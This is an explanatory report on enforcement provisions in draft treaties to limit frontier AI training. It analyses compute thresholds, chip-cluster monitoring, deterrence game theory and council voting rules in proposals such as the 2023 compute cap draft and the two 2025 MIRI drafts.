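# Enforcement provisions in draft treaties to limit frontier AI development

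## Why would limits on AI training need enforcement?

Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups have published several draft treaties that would cap or halt the training of the most powerful AI systems. During training, computers repeatedly adjust a model's internal numbers until the model performs well. For the leading models, this takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and that hardware can be counted under a treaty. The drafts mostly rely on a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a developer must report a training run, get approval for it, or not start it. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. No state has signed any of these drafts.

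The drafters mainly fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, and they expect its makers to lose control of it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop large training runs, possibly for decades. This text, the November 2025 MIRI draft, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that members would forgo useful AI capabilities and that the United States would give up its lead. They also estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a US-Chinese pause without enforcement elsewhere would last until the next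 developer caught up, likely a couple of years.

A government that limits AI training would give up something valuable that a rival might secretly keep. Whether governments would comply without enforcement depends on what they could gain by violating the treaty.

### Three kinds of problem

Scholars of international relations have sorted agreements by that gain since the 1980s. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, credits the approach to Arthur Stein, who separated "coordination" from "collaboration" in 1982, and to Duncan Snidal, who made nearly the same distinction three years later. Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, objected to the habit of treating the prisoner's dilemma as the whole problem of cooperation.

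The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of a collaboration problem, in which all states prefer mutual restraint to mutual violation, yet each gains by violating while the others comply. Suppose two states agree to a training cap and score the possible outcomes as below, with State A's score first. The numbers are illustrative, and for now only their order matters.

| | State B keeps the cap | State B trains above it |
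|---|---|---|
| **State A keeps the cap** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **State A trains above it** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the cap, A scores 5 by cheating and 3 by complying. If B cheats, A scores 1 by cheating and 0 by complying. B faces the same choice, so both cheat and score 1 each, when they could have scored 3 each by complying. Talking does not help, because each would promise to comply whether or not it meant to. According to Fearon, Stein used the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union as his example.

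If a state that trains alone above the cap gets a system it cannot control, its payoff might be 2 instead of 5. A state whose rival complies would then prefer to comply as well, because complying yields 3 and cheating yields 2. A state whose rival cheats would still prefer to cheat, because cheating yields 1 and complying yields 0. This is an assurance problem, in which each state would rather comply if the others do, and violates only for fear that they will not. Inspectors who can show each side that the other's data centres comply with the cap largely solve this problem.

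A coordination problem is milder, because states must agree on one of several arrangements but none gains by departing from it afterward. Fearon's examples include radio and air traffic conventions. A training treaty also has coordination problems, such as how to count FLOP when chips do arithmetic at different precisions. Two governments may want different conventions, but each loses if they don't share one.

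One treaty can therefore contain all three kinds of problem. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, matches races for capability to the prisoner's dilemma, the adoption of safe practices to the assurance game (or stag hunt), and standard-setting to coordination. The type of problem affects which institution is suitable. Martin (1992), in *Interests, power, and multilateralism*, argued that multilateral organisations can be an efficient answer to coordination problems, but not to collaboration problems such as the prisoner's dilemma. A standing conference could settle how to count FLOP, but it would do little about the payoff of 5 in the table.

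Fearon thinks nearly every agreement involves both a coordination problem and a prisoner's dilemma. Governments first bargain over terms, which resembles coordination between parties who want different things. They then have to enforce the deal, which resembles the prisoner's dilemma. The two stages affect each other. Governments that expect a deal to be unenforceable have no reason to negotiate seriously, since they can agree to terms they don't intend to observe. Lopsided deals are also harder to enforce, because the state that gets less is more tempted to renege. Both points are relevant to a training cap that would freeze or erase one country's lead.

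### When repetition is enough

Rivals keep some agreements that no court enforces, and the usual explanation is that they expect to deal with each other again. In the table, a state scores T = 5 for cheating on a partner who complies, R = 3 for mutual restraint and P = 1 for mutual racing. Let d, between 0 and 1, be the weight a state puts on the next round compared with the present one. Suppose both states follow a rule known as the grim trigger, under which each complies until the other cheats and then races forever.

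A state that always complies collects R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d). A state that cheats collects T once and P in every later round, or T + dP/(1 − d). Complying is at least as good when

R/(1 − d) ≥ T + dP/(1 − d).

Multiplying through by (1 − d) and rearranging gives

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the scores above, the right-hand side is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. A state keeps the cap if it values the next round at least half as much as this one.

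The slower the detection, the more states must value future payoffs for the limits to hold. If cheating goes unseen for two rounds, the violator collects 5 twice before the racing starts, the condition becomes d² ≥ 0.5, and d must reach about 0.71. With four unseen rounds, it must reach about 0.84. Fearon derives the same relation in continuous time, where a state's discount rate multiplied by the detection lag must stay below a limit set by the payoffs. If the discount rate doubles, the longest allowable lag halves. Martin notes that the threat to retaliate must also be credible.

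This argument assumes that the violator will be worse off in later rounds, which may be false for superintelligence. Suppose one successful violation gives the violator a lasting lead, worth V in every later round. V then replaces P, and the condition becomes d ≥ (T − R)/(T − V). Once V is as large as R, the right-hand side reaches 1 and no amount of patience satisfies the condition. If the violation instead ends in the disaster that the drafters fear, nobody is left to retaliate. In either case, the threat to race later no longer deters the violator, so a penalty has to arrive before the violation succeeds.

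*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long a US-Chinese pause on AI development could last if both countries gain from restraint but each would gain more by advancing in secret. Deterring a breakout requires monitoring, so in the model cooperation can hold only while the cost of monitoring stays within what each country gains from the pause. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier. In a worked example, a trailing country needs 12 months to catch a halted leader at the start of the pause and 5.74 months two years later. The agreement stops being sustainable at month 18.9, when the response window falls below 6.89 months. Halving the cost of monitoring moves that date to month 31.8, and doubling it makes the agreement unsustainable from the start.

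The exact figures in months are not very reliable, because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, takes the national payoffs as given, and calls the calibration illustrative. The direction of the result is more reliable, and it bears on a choice in the November 2025 MIRI draft, which would put AI chips under monitoring but not destroy them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the worry that a state could then break out quickly. They estimate that rebuilding might take a decade or more if the world had decommissioned its chips and the factories that make them.

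### A test for deterrence

If there may be no next round, the decision to examine is a single one: cheat now, or not. Let G be what a violator gains if nobody stops it, and L what it loses if other states punish it. Let p be the chance that they detect the violation, and q the chance that punishment follows detection. A violator then faces punishment with probability pq and gets away with it with probability 1 − pq. The threat deters cheating when

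pqL ≥ (1 − pq)G.

In the illustrative figures below, a good inspection system catches four in five violations (p = 0.8), and only what happens after detection varies.

| Chance that punishment follows detection (q) | Chance of punishment overall (pq) | Loss needed to deter (L) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.72 | about 0.39G |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 1.5G |
| 0 | 0 | no loss is large enough |

If punishment nearly always follows detection, a penalty (L) well under half the gain from a violation (G) is enough to deter it. If punishment follows detection half the time (q = 0.5), as in the middle row, the penalty must be 1.5G, and even perfect detection would lower that only to G. The bottom row describes a state that can veto the ruling against itself. In that case, neither a larger penalty nor better inspection raises the left side of the inequality above zero.

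*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on cooperation and deterrence between AI powers, distinguishes verification, which gives states information about each other, from enforcement, which changes the payoffs for a state that defects. In the test, verification raises p, and enforcement has to supply q and L. A treaty with inspectors but no agreed response to violations provides only verification. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which studies chips that would restrict what their owners can run, warns that agreements resting on verification alone would become unstable and dangerous if key states believed that a member could suddenly defect.

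The test also overstates how well late punishment deters, because it assumes that a punished violator loses G. If sanctions take effect only after the forbidden system exists, the violator keeps G and also suffers L, so deterrence requires pqL ≥ G. The loss needed then rises to about 1.39G in the top row and 2.5G in the middle row. A state that has a decisive military advantage by then may not suffer L at all.

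### Is there anything to gain by cheating?

Everything so far treats G as positive. Some advocates of a halt deny it, and the disagreement decides how much enforcement a treaty needs.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI development with other races that harm everyone involved. It concludes that, under its stronger assumptions, universal acceleration is the only stable outcome, even though every actor would prefer joint restraint. Under its weaker assumptions, acceleration is one stable outcome and there may be others. It lists the lack of any global authority and the ease of hiding software among the obstacles to restraint. Critics of a pause make a similar argument. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage, and pointed to a plan by the Chinese company Alibaba to invest over 53 billion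 dollars in pursuit of superintelligence.

In the notes to their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues describe a race to superintelligence as "lose-lose" and the incentive to defect as "illusory", because everyone, including the winner, would lose control of the result. On that view, the payoff of 5 in the table does not exist, and the remaining reason to defect is fear of the other side, which inspections can reduce. The draft still authorises sabotage and military strikes as a last resort. They explain that deterrence must also hold for actors who "wrongly perceive" superintelligence as beneficial.

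If limits need enforcement because some actors misperceive the payoffs, those actors would include the two states that are supposed to run the agreement. According to Scher and colleagues, neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. A government acts on the payoffs it believes in, so an illusory gain tempts it as much as a real one.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), two of whom work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, make the dispute easier to analyze by letting the type of game depend on the stakes. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause, and the outcome depends mainly on how much harm losing control would do relative to the value of a safe victory. If the harm is large enough, both states pause voluntarily. If it is small and the rivals are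 close, both race, a case that includes the prisoner's dilemma. Between these levels, the outcome depends on trust, and either a joint pause or a joint race can be stable. In the fourth possible outcome, the leading state pauses while the trailing state continues because it sees a chance to overtake.

A rough calculation, much simpler than the model used by Roussel and colleagues, shows where the line between collaboration and assurance falls. Suppose two equal states each value a safe victory at 1 and a catastrophe at −C, and a joint pause is worth 0.5 to each because it gives them an even chance of an eventual safe victory. Roussel and colleagues put the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15 per cent. If a state that races alone is sure to win unless there is a catastrophe, its expected payoff is 0.85 − 0.15C, which is better than the pause only if C is below about 2.3. A government that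 accepts the 15 per cent estimate and thinks human extinction is even three times as bad as victory is good would therefore keep to a working pause. But a government that puts the risk at 2 per cent expects 0.98 − 0.02C, and is tempted to race unless C is at least 24. The disagreement over which game the states are playing is therefore largely about how dangerous the technology is, and two governments negotiating with each other can give different answers.

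Roussel and colleagues cite expert statements and opinion polls as signs that perceived danger is rising, though they grant that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited. Polls of the American public are weak evidence of what a security council in Beijing or Washington believes. A treaty designed only for the assurance problem works only while every capable government shares the drafters' fear. Designing for the harder collaboration problem is more demanding and can backfire. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself endanger a state's security. Even so, drafts should be tested against the collaboration problem, because that is where a government has a reason to cheat.

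### The two systems that the drafts copy

The drafters base much of the enforcement machinery on two existing treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for all its members. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, checks declared sites, and any member may request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site in another member's territory. An Executive Council of member states can recommend penalties, including sanctions, and take grave cases to the United Nations. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, lets five states keep nuclear weapons while all other members renounce them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is older than the treaty and answers to a Board of Governors drawn from its member states, inspects nuclear material in the states that renounced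 nuclear weapons to check that none of it goes into bombs. In the deterrence test, p depends on the inspectors in both systems, while q and L depend on what governments do with the inspectors' findings.

In *Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence*, Llerena (2023) bases a proposed AI regime on precedents of this kind, but notes nuclear experts' caution that the two technologies differ and the IAEA may be a poor template. They also differ in how much failure a treaty can tolerate. The NPT is still in force even though India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside it, and North Korea left it and built them too. Scher and colleagues liken the creation of a single superintelligence by a state outside their agreement to a mass thermonuclear exchange. By that standard, one such state would be enough to defeat the agreement's purpose.

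## Which published proposals contain enforcement terms, and what rule would each enforce?

Some of the published proposals set a limit in FLOP so that governments can recognise a violation quickly. Speed matters if one hidden project could defeat the treaty. Other proposals leave the limit to later negotiation, or to experts who would judge how dangerous a system is.

### Draft treaties and plans for a treaty

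Three of the proposals are complete drafts in treaty language. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) was the first, with fourteen articles that borrow from the NPT and the CWC. Andrea Miotti, who worked at the AI company Conjecture, wrote it with Akash Wasil. MIRI produced the other two. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appeared in September 2025 on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its drafters warn that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. Two months later, Scher and colleagues published a revised text built around the United States and China. Both MIRI drafts describe their numbers as guesses and leave many definitions to unwritten annexes.

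Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC) is a treaty blueprint from 2023. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists it among the proposals written in the style of a multilateral treaty.

The remaining texts describe what a treaty or institution should do. The MAGIC plan would create a Multinational AGI Consortium, a single laboratory with exclusive rights to the most advanced work. *A Narrow Path*, from the campaign group ControlAI, sets out policies in three phases, the first aiming to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, outlines a general agreement to which later protocols would add detail. The Conditional Treaty, despite its name, is a list of recommended provisions.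 The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, first proposed it in TIME in 2024, and Scholefield and colleagues developed it in 2025.

| Text | Authors | Date | Form and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 compute cap draft | Miotti and Wasil | November 2023 | Fourteen treaty articles, offered as a template |
| TAISC | Bilge | 2023 | Treaty blueprint |
| MAGIC | Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis | 2023 | Plan for an institution |
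| *A Narrow Path* | Miotti, Bilge, Kasten and Newport | 2024 | Policy plan |
| CIGI Framework Convention | Cass-Beggs and colleagues | 2024 | Outline of a convention with later protocols |
| Conditional Treaty | Existential Risk Observatory; Scholefield and colleagues | 2024 article, March 2025 paper | List of recommended provisions |
| September 2025 MIRI draft | MIRI | September 2025 | Annotated treaty articles, labelled tentative |
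| November 2025 MIRI draft | Scher and colleagues | November 2025 | Fifteen annotated articles, labelled an example |

The 2023 compute cap draft is written as a treaty but contains little enforcement. Under Article V, each state promises to take "appropriate measures" to enforce the treaty, report where its large concentrations of advanced chips are, and negotiate a protocol for investigations by independent evaluators. Article VI commits states to good-faith talks on an international agency. Each state must also rehearse an emergency plan for stopping a training run before or just after it crosses the limit, and report suspected dangerous projects to the United Nations Security Council. No article sets a penalty for violations. In the deterrence test, the draft leaves most of p, and all of q and L, to later talks.

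The draft would take effect 60 days after the second ratification, so two states could bring it into force before anyone had agreed on an inspectorate, even if neither state had a large data centre.

A framework convention postpones enforcement because governments first accept general obligations and negotiate the specific ones later. A state can join the convention without joining the protocol that would bind it. The United States, for example, joined the UN climate convention but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. Scholefield and colleagues cite two legal scholars, José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, who recommend listing the protocols, setting deadlines for negotiating them and specifying verification, all from the start. The CIGI text suggests a council for political decisions, an agency to monitor implementation and a mechanism to settle disputes.

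The two MIRI drafts are the most detailed on enforcement, with articles on chip monitoring, inspections, disputes, Protective Actions (sabotage, seizure or military action to stop superintelligence) and withdrawal. Scher and colleagues reprinted only the main text of the November draft on 15 July 2026, in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI's second conference. They left the thresholds and the description of enforcement unchanged and refer readers to the full paper for the articles. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, covers all fifteen articles, with the numbers unchanged.

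Another plan, *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence*, would concentrate most frontier computing power in a few secure facilities under an international organisation. The organisation could cut off access to the chips and models it controls. States would also have their own means of stopping dangerous work, from collective off-switches to unilateral intervention in extreme cases. These are enforcement terms, though the parties would adjust the thresholds over time.

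### Where the numerical limits fall

Five of the texts have directly comparable thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues report the TAISC figures and trace the MAGIC figure to a separate 2023 policy paper by Miotti and Wasil.

| Text | Limits on a training run, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| 2023 compute cap draft | Regulation above 10²¹ (Danger Threshold); ban above 10²⁴ (Moratorium Threshold) |
| TAISC | Only a joint laboratory may train above 10²³; nobody may train above 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
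| MAGIC | Only the consortium may train above 10²⁴ |
| Both MIRI drafts | Approval needed above 10²²; ban above 10²⁴, or above 10²³ for post-training |

Except for TAISC's outright ban, these limits are well below the thresholds that governments have adopted. The European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose systemic risk, and the Biden administration's 2023 executive order required reports only above 10²⁶. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can predict at what scale a model becomes dangerous. Their ban would have stopped DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI estimates in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that a training run at the banned level would cost around a million dollars.

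The 2023 draft and the MIRI drafts both use the figure 10²⁴ but forbid different things. Article II of Miotti's 2023 draft prohibits the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above the threshold. According to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it by mid-2025, and developers had released many of them for anyone to download. Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people from using those models. A government that ratified the 2023 text today would therefore be in breach almost immediately, as would most other parties, so a breach would not help identify a state that is racing to develop frontier AI.

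The MIRI drafts instead leave existing models in use and restrict further training. Post-training normally means the training that developers give a model after its main run, but the drafts also apply the term to any training of a model that predates the treaty. Without the lower limit of 10²³ for such training, a company could keep improving a model that was already above the cap.

Article II of both drafts defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters, but does not state whether successive runs on the same model are added together under the post-training limit. A developer could stop just below a threshold, save the model and start again. An annex could close this gap by counting all the computation that has gone into a model since the treaty took effect.

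The drafts also count computing operations differently. The 2023 draft defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers commonly train large models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which are faster to process. Read literally, the cap might not cover such a run, and a government accused of cheating could argue that it doesn't. The MIRI drafts count operations both in the format used and as their 16-bit equivalent, then use the higher total.

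Computation is only a proxy for what the drafters fear, so both groups also ban the dangerous systems directly. Miotti's draft prohibits human-level AI at any level of computation. The MIRI drafts prohibit superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that ability, and a state caught with a secret data centre would deny that it was pursuing superintelligence. The MIRI drafts therefore require the parties to presume that any project exceeding the training limits without authorisation aims at superintelligence. An accuser then has to show that the project exceeded the limits without approval, but not what its leaders intended. This makes a ruling easier to reach, which should raise q.

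### Permission below the ban

The drafts allow training between the lower and upper thresholds, subject to conditions. The 2023 draft requires a developer in this range to show its own government that it follows suitable safeguards, such as information security, risk assessment and outside audits. Each state decides what is adequate, so a state that wants its companies to move faster can set easy conditions without breaking the treaty.

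Both MIRI drafts let an international body decide whether a training run may go ahead, but they have opposite rules for what happens if that body does not respond. Under the September draft, a state reports the planned run to the International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA), with the training code and an estimate of the computation. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the run may go ahead. The agency can extend its review any number of times, and the state can appeal against excessive delay.

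Under the November draft, no run may start until on-site inspectors representing the United States and China approve it in writing. The run may use only techniques on an approved list, so that a developer cannot apply forbidden research in a run of permitted size. Either country's inspectors may refuse or demand changes, and the article doesn't limit their grounds. If the agency were overworked, the November rule would delay harmless runs, whereas the September rule would let a dangerous one through. The November rule is better for deterrence because a state that starts a run without both approvals has clearly broken it.

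That clarity would require many inspectors. MIRI compares a cluster of 16 H100s, NVIDIA's widely used AI chips, to the computing equipment of a well-funded university laboratory. Such a laboratory would reach the approval threshold after about a week of continuous training. The draft lets its technical body presume approval for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. This would shorten the queue for approval, but developers could disguise a prohibited project as any of these activities.

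### What sixteen chips can do

The training limits work only if developers cannot exceed them on unmonitored hardware. Both MIRI drafts therefore require states to declare and monitor every covered chip cluster, meaning any set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity. Splitting a cluster among buildings does not exempt it if the chips are connected by fast links or work together on one task. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. According to the notes to the September draft, the cluster limit is twice the one the book describes as clearly safe.

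Scher and colleagues assume that a developer trains in 8-bit arithmetic and uses half of the chips' theoretical capacity, which they consider realistic but optimistic. One H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and about twice as many in 8-bit. Sixteen of them therefore deliver

16 × (990 × 10¹²) × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

Dividing each threshold by that rate gives the training time.

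| Threshold in the MIRI drafts | Computation | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Approval needed | 10²² FLOP | 7.3 days |
| Post-training ban | 10²³ FLOP | 73 days |
| Training ban | 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years |

Scher and colleagues conclude that undeclared chips could feasibly reach the approval threshold, but that reaching the training ban would be somewhat impractical. Their notes on the chip limit do not discuss the middle row, the post-training limit. A group with half a million dollars' worth of chips, all legally outside the monitoring system, could break that limit in under eleven weeks. It could start from a powerful model that is already free to download, so this violation would be more useful than spending two years training a weak model from scratch. Scher and colleagues mention 8 H100-equivalents as a possible lower chip limit. That would double the time to 146 days, but inspectors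 would then have to find even smaller clusters.

A state that hides a larger cluster can train a model much faster. At the same rate per chip, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 11,700 chip-days, so roughly 390 H100s could finish it in a month. The chips would cost around $12 million at the 2025 price, a small sum for a government.

However, crossing the line would gain that state little, since dozens of existing models are already above it. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take a hundred times as much computation, which is about 39,000 chips running for a month or 10,000 running for nearly four months. The low threshold therefore gives other governments time to respond before the violator has anything worth keeping, provided they detect the violation early. In the deterrence test, a punishment that arrives within that time deprives the violator of G.

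Better training methods shorten the interval. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, matching the capability of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP after two years and 1.2 × 10²² after four. Sixteen unmonitored H100s could then reach in nine days a level of capability that takes them two years now. A fixed cap on computation would lose most of its effect within four or five years unless treaty members kept lowering it or stopped the research that makes training more efficient.

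The 2023 draft relies on lowering the cap, and its members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds. The MIRI drafts provide for lowering the cap and also restrict research. Their Director-General may change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. Waiting for an annual meeting could allow one state to exploit a sudden advance for months. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer architecture behind modern language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2.

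### Rules that depend on a judgement of risk

Some proposals base their rules on how dangerous an AI system is, because numerical thresholds become outdated as training methods improve. The CIGI text suggests four tiers. Low-risk AI would need no international regulation, and higher-risk AI would need a licence based on common standards. Only a joint laboratory could develop very high-risk AI, and nobody could develop AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity until adequate safeguards exist. However, two governments could place the same system in different tiers, and neither could be proved wrong.

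*A Narrow Path* would prohibit AI systems from improving other AI systems. In an online discussion, a critic called this rule either too unpopular to implement or too weak to be useful. A reply defending the plan said the ban covers only "found systems", meaning AI produced by mathematical optimisation rather than software written by people. Another reader pointed out that this definition still seems to include nearly all useful modern AI, such as ChatGPT. To enforce the rule, inspectors would have to find out what a company's AI models are working on, which is much harder than counting the chips in a building.

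The Conditional Treaty combines a number with a judgement. Under the 2025 version, a model would go through four steps:

1. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, set a compute threshold and decide how to calculate it. Scholefield and colleagues do not propose a figure.
2. Developers above the threshold undergo audits. Public auditors test the model during its development, with at least partial access to its inner workings, and try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Accredited private firms may check the developer's security and risk management. The institutes may also demand a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk stays below a set level.
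3. The institutes judge whether the model poses an unacceptable risk through loss of control, other malfunctions or malicious use.
4. If they find that it does, the states that joined the treaty ensure that its development pauses.

This approach asks much less of governments than an immediate ban. In the TIME article, the Existential Risk Observatory argued that the treaty would not affect any AI that existed at the time or future systems built for a single task. The 2024 version has a broader trigger than the 2025 version, which pauses individual models and sets no figure for acceptable risk. Under the 2024 version, once AI came too close to loss of control, each member would halt all potentially unsafe training within its borders. A laboratory could continue only by showing that its model's risk of loss of control was below, for example, 0.002 per cent a year.

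No existing test could support a figure as precise as 0.002 per cent. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that evaluation is an immature science, and they quote the British institute's statement that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. They also describe the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that does badly on a test of dangerous abilities is probably safe in that respect, but one that does well is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that can answer questions about biology may not be able to help a novice build a weapon. A government that wanted to continue development could therefore dispute almost any alarming result, whether or not it did so in good faith.

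A government that would lose by an adverse finding would also have influence over the body that decides. The Existential Risk Observatory prefers safety institutes because they are public and so independent of the private laboratories, but a public institute still answers to its government. Scholefield and colleagues report that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in their own country, and would need to recognise one another's results. In practice, American and Chinese bodies would each judge their own country's models. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no official national institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work.

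A state in this position can gain by delaying. In the payoff table for the training cap, a state whose rival complies scores 5 by racing and 3 by complying. Racing would breach a fixed cap, but under the Conditional Treaty the state can race and score 5 legally until its institute reaches a finding. Until then, other states have no breach to detect or punish, so pq is zero. If Chinese developers are about six months behind American ones, as Scher and colleagues estimate, a Chinese finding that came only six months after an American pause would erase the American lead.

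The wording makes it easier to delay a pause. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes should be "convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But a pause follows only if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable. If an institute is unsure either way, no pause is triggered, and that may be the usual result for frontier models. Even after a finding of unacceptable risk, the government that has to carry out the pause may want to avoid it.

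A government would be less tempted to delay if it believed its own institute's warnings, because the treaty's main problem would then be assurance. Righetti's proposal to agree in advance on experiments whose results would persuade policymakers would also help. One such experiment is a controlled trial of whether non-experts could build a biological weapon with a model's help. The British and American institutes have already jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so a second country's experts can take part in testing, at least among allies.

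A stronger correction would be to halt development at each audit until both the home institute and a foreign one cleared the model. A slow judgement would then hold back the state that caused it. But this would turn the Conditional Treaty into a licensing system much like the one in the November 2025 MIRI draft, and remove some of the leniency that might persuade governments to sign.

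## Who would rule that a state had broken the limits, and could that state block the ruling?

The two MIRI drafts would have different councils rule on whether a state had broken the limits. A majority could rule against any state under the September 2025 draft, but the United States and China could each block a ruling against itself under the November 2025 draft. Deterrence depends partly on q, the chance that punishment follows once other states detect a violation, and states cannot punish a violation together until some body has decided that it happened.

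### Fifteen members and a majority vote

The September draft on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website gives its International Superintelligence Agency the same three organs as the chemical weapons inspectorate. A Conference of the Parties, in which every party has one vote, meets at least once a year. It decides overall policy and adopts the budget. A Technical Secretariat under a Director-General monitors compliance. An Executive Council hears accusations and decides whether a state has broken the treaty.

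Five of the council's 15 seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain). The conference elects ten other states, spread by region, for two-year terms. Each member has one vote. Appointing or removing the Director-General takes a two-thirds majority, while a ruling on a violation takes a simple majority. The permanent members therefore don't have the veto they have at the UN.

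An accused member may vote on its own case, because the draft has no rule on conflicts of interest. Its own vote would rarely be enough to block a ruling. With all 15 members present, eight have to support a ruling, so the accused would need seven others to vote no or abstain. It would be easier to prevent the vote by staying away. The council needs two-thirds of its members, or ten, to hold a vote, so an accused member could prevent one if five others stayed away too. The five permanent members would need one more member to join them.

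The draft also leaves open whether a majority means eight of the 15 members or just over half of those present, which could be as few as six. A state that lost its case by six votes to four would probably dispute whether six was enough. The draft is clearer about other votes, since approving a short-notice inspection takes a majority of the council and changing a training threshold takes a majority of the members present and voting.

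The agency can use some of its powers without a council ruling. If monitoring of a declared training run reveals worrying capabilities, the agency can order a pause. If its inspectors cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, the operator has to switch the chips off. These orders could stop a suspicious run long before the council voted on it, but only at a site that the agency already monitors.

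A great power that signed this text would find it hard to gain a veto later, because changing the voting procedure requires an amendment, which any single party can defeat by rejecting it.

### Two governments that must agree

Two months later, Scher and colleagues replaced this structure with one that has no conference of all parties. Its Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and may later admit others. All "proactive" decisions require consensus, and each member can veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, which takes over the Secretariat's work. The council can invite other parties to its debates and show them sensitive information, but they cannot vote.

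The reasons for the change are mostly practical. According to Scher and colleagues, no agreement would be viable without both countries, and powerful states will join only if the terms suit their security and economic interests. A small council can also change the rules quickly as the technology changes. The design centralises as little as possible. Each country runs its own verification effort, and the technical body must give both everything it learns, unfiltered. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the INF and START treaties on nuclear missiles, under which Washington and Moscow each checked the other's compliance.

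They also write that their council emulates the IAEA's Board of Governors, which oversees nuclear inspections. But the voting rules are very different, because none of the Board's 35 members has a veto.

The drawback of the later design is that either power can block a ruling against itself. If China presented proof of a secret American data centre, the United States could withhold its consent to an inspection, a finding of breach and every remedy. The word "proactive" might offer a way around this, since a ruling on a complaint is arguably reactive, but the draft neither defines the word nor provides another voting rule. Majority voting would not help while the council has two members, because both would still have to agree. If the accused state could not vote, its main rival would decide the case alone.

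A ruling that a superpower rejects might change little anyway. The United States concluded that Russia had broken the INF treaty without confirmation from any court or council. It made the accusation public in 2014, Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Under the November draft, China could likewise judge the United States on its own evidence and respond with sanctions, or as a last resort with a Protective Action, without waiting for a ruling. With the veto, q for a superpower therefore depends mostly on the other superpower, but it is not zero. The veto also lets either superpower block a finding that it has misused force.

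A collective ruling would matter most to third countries. The Netherlands, for example, makes the most advanced chip-making machines. If the United States and China accused each other of cheating and there were no collective ruling, the Dutch government would have to decide whom to believe before it stopped selling the machines to either country.

Under a consensus rule, adding members to the council would not remove the veto, and it would make rulings against states outside the council less likely. Suppose such a state has broken the limits, and each council member independently votes to say so with probability a. With n members and a consensus rule, the chance of a ruling against the state is aⁿ. With 15 members and a majority rule, it is the chance that at least eight vote in favour.

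| Voting rule and accused state | Chance of a ruling if a = 0.9 | Chance of a ruling if a = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus of two, outsider accused | 81% | 36% |
| Consensus of five, outsider accused | 59% | 8% |
| Consensus, council member accused and votes no | 0% | 0% |
| Majority of 15, outsider accused | over 99% | 79% |
| Majority of 15, council member accused and votes no | over 99% | 69% |

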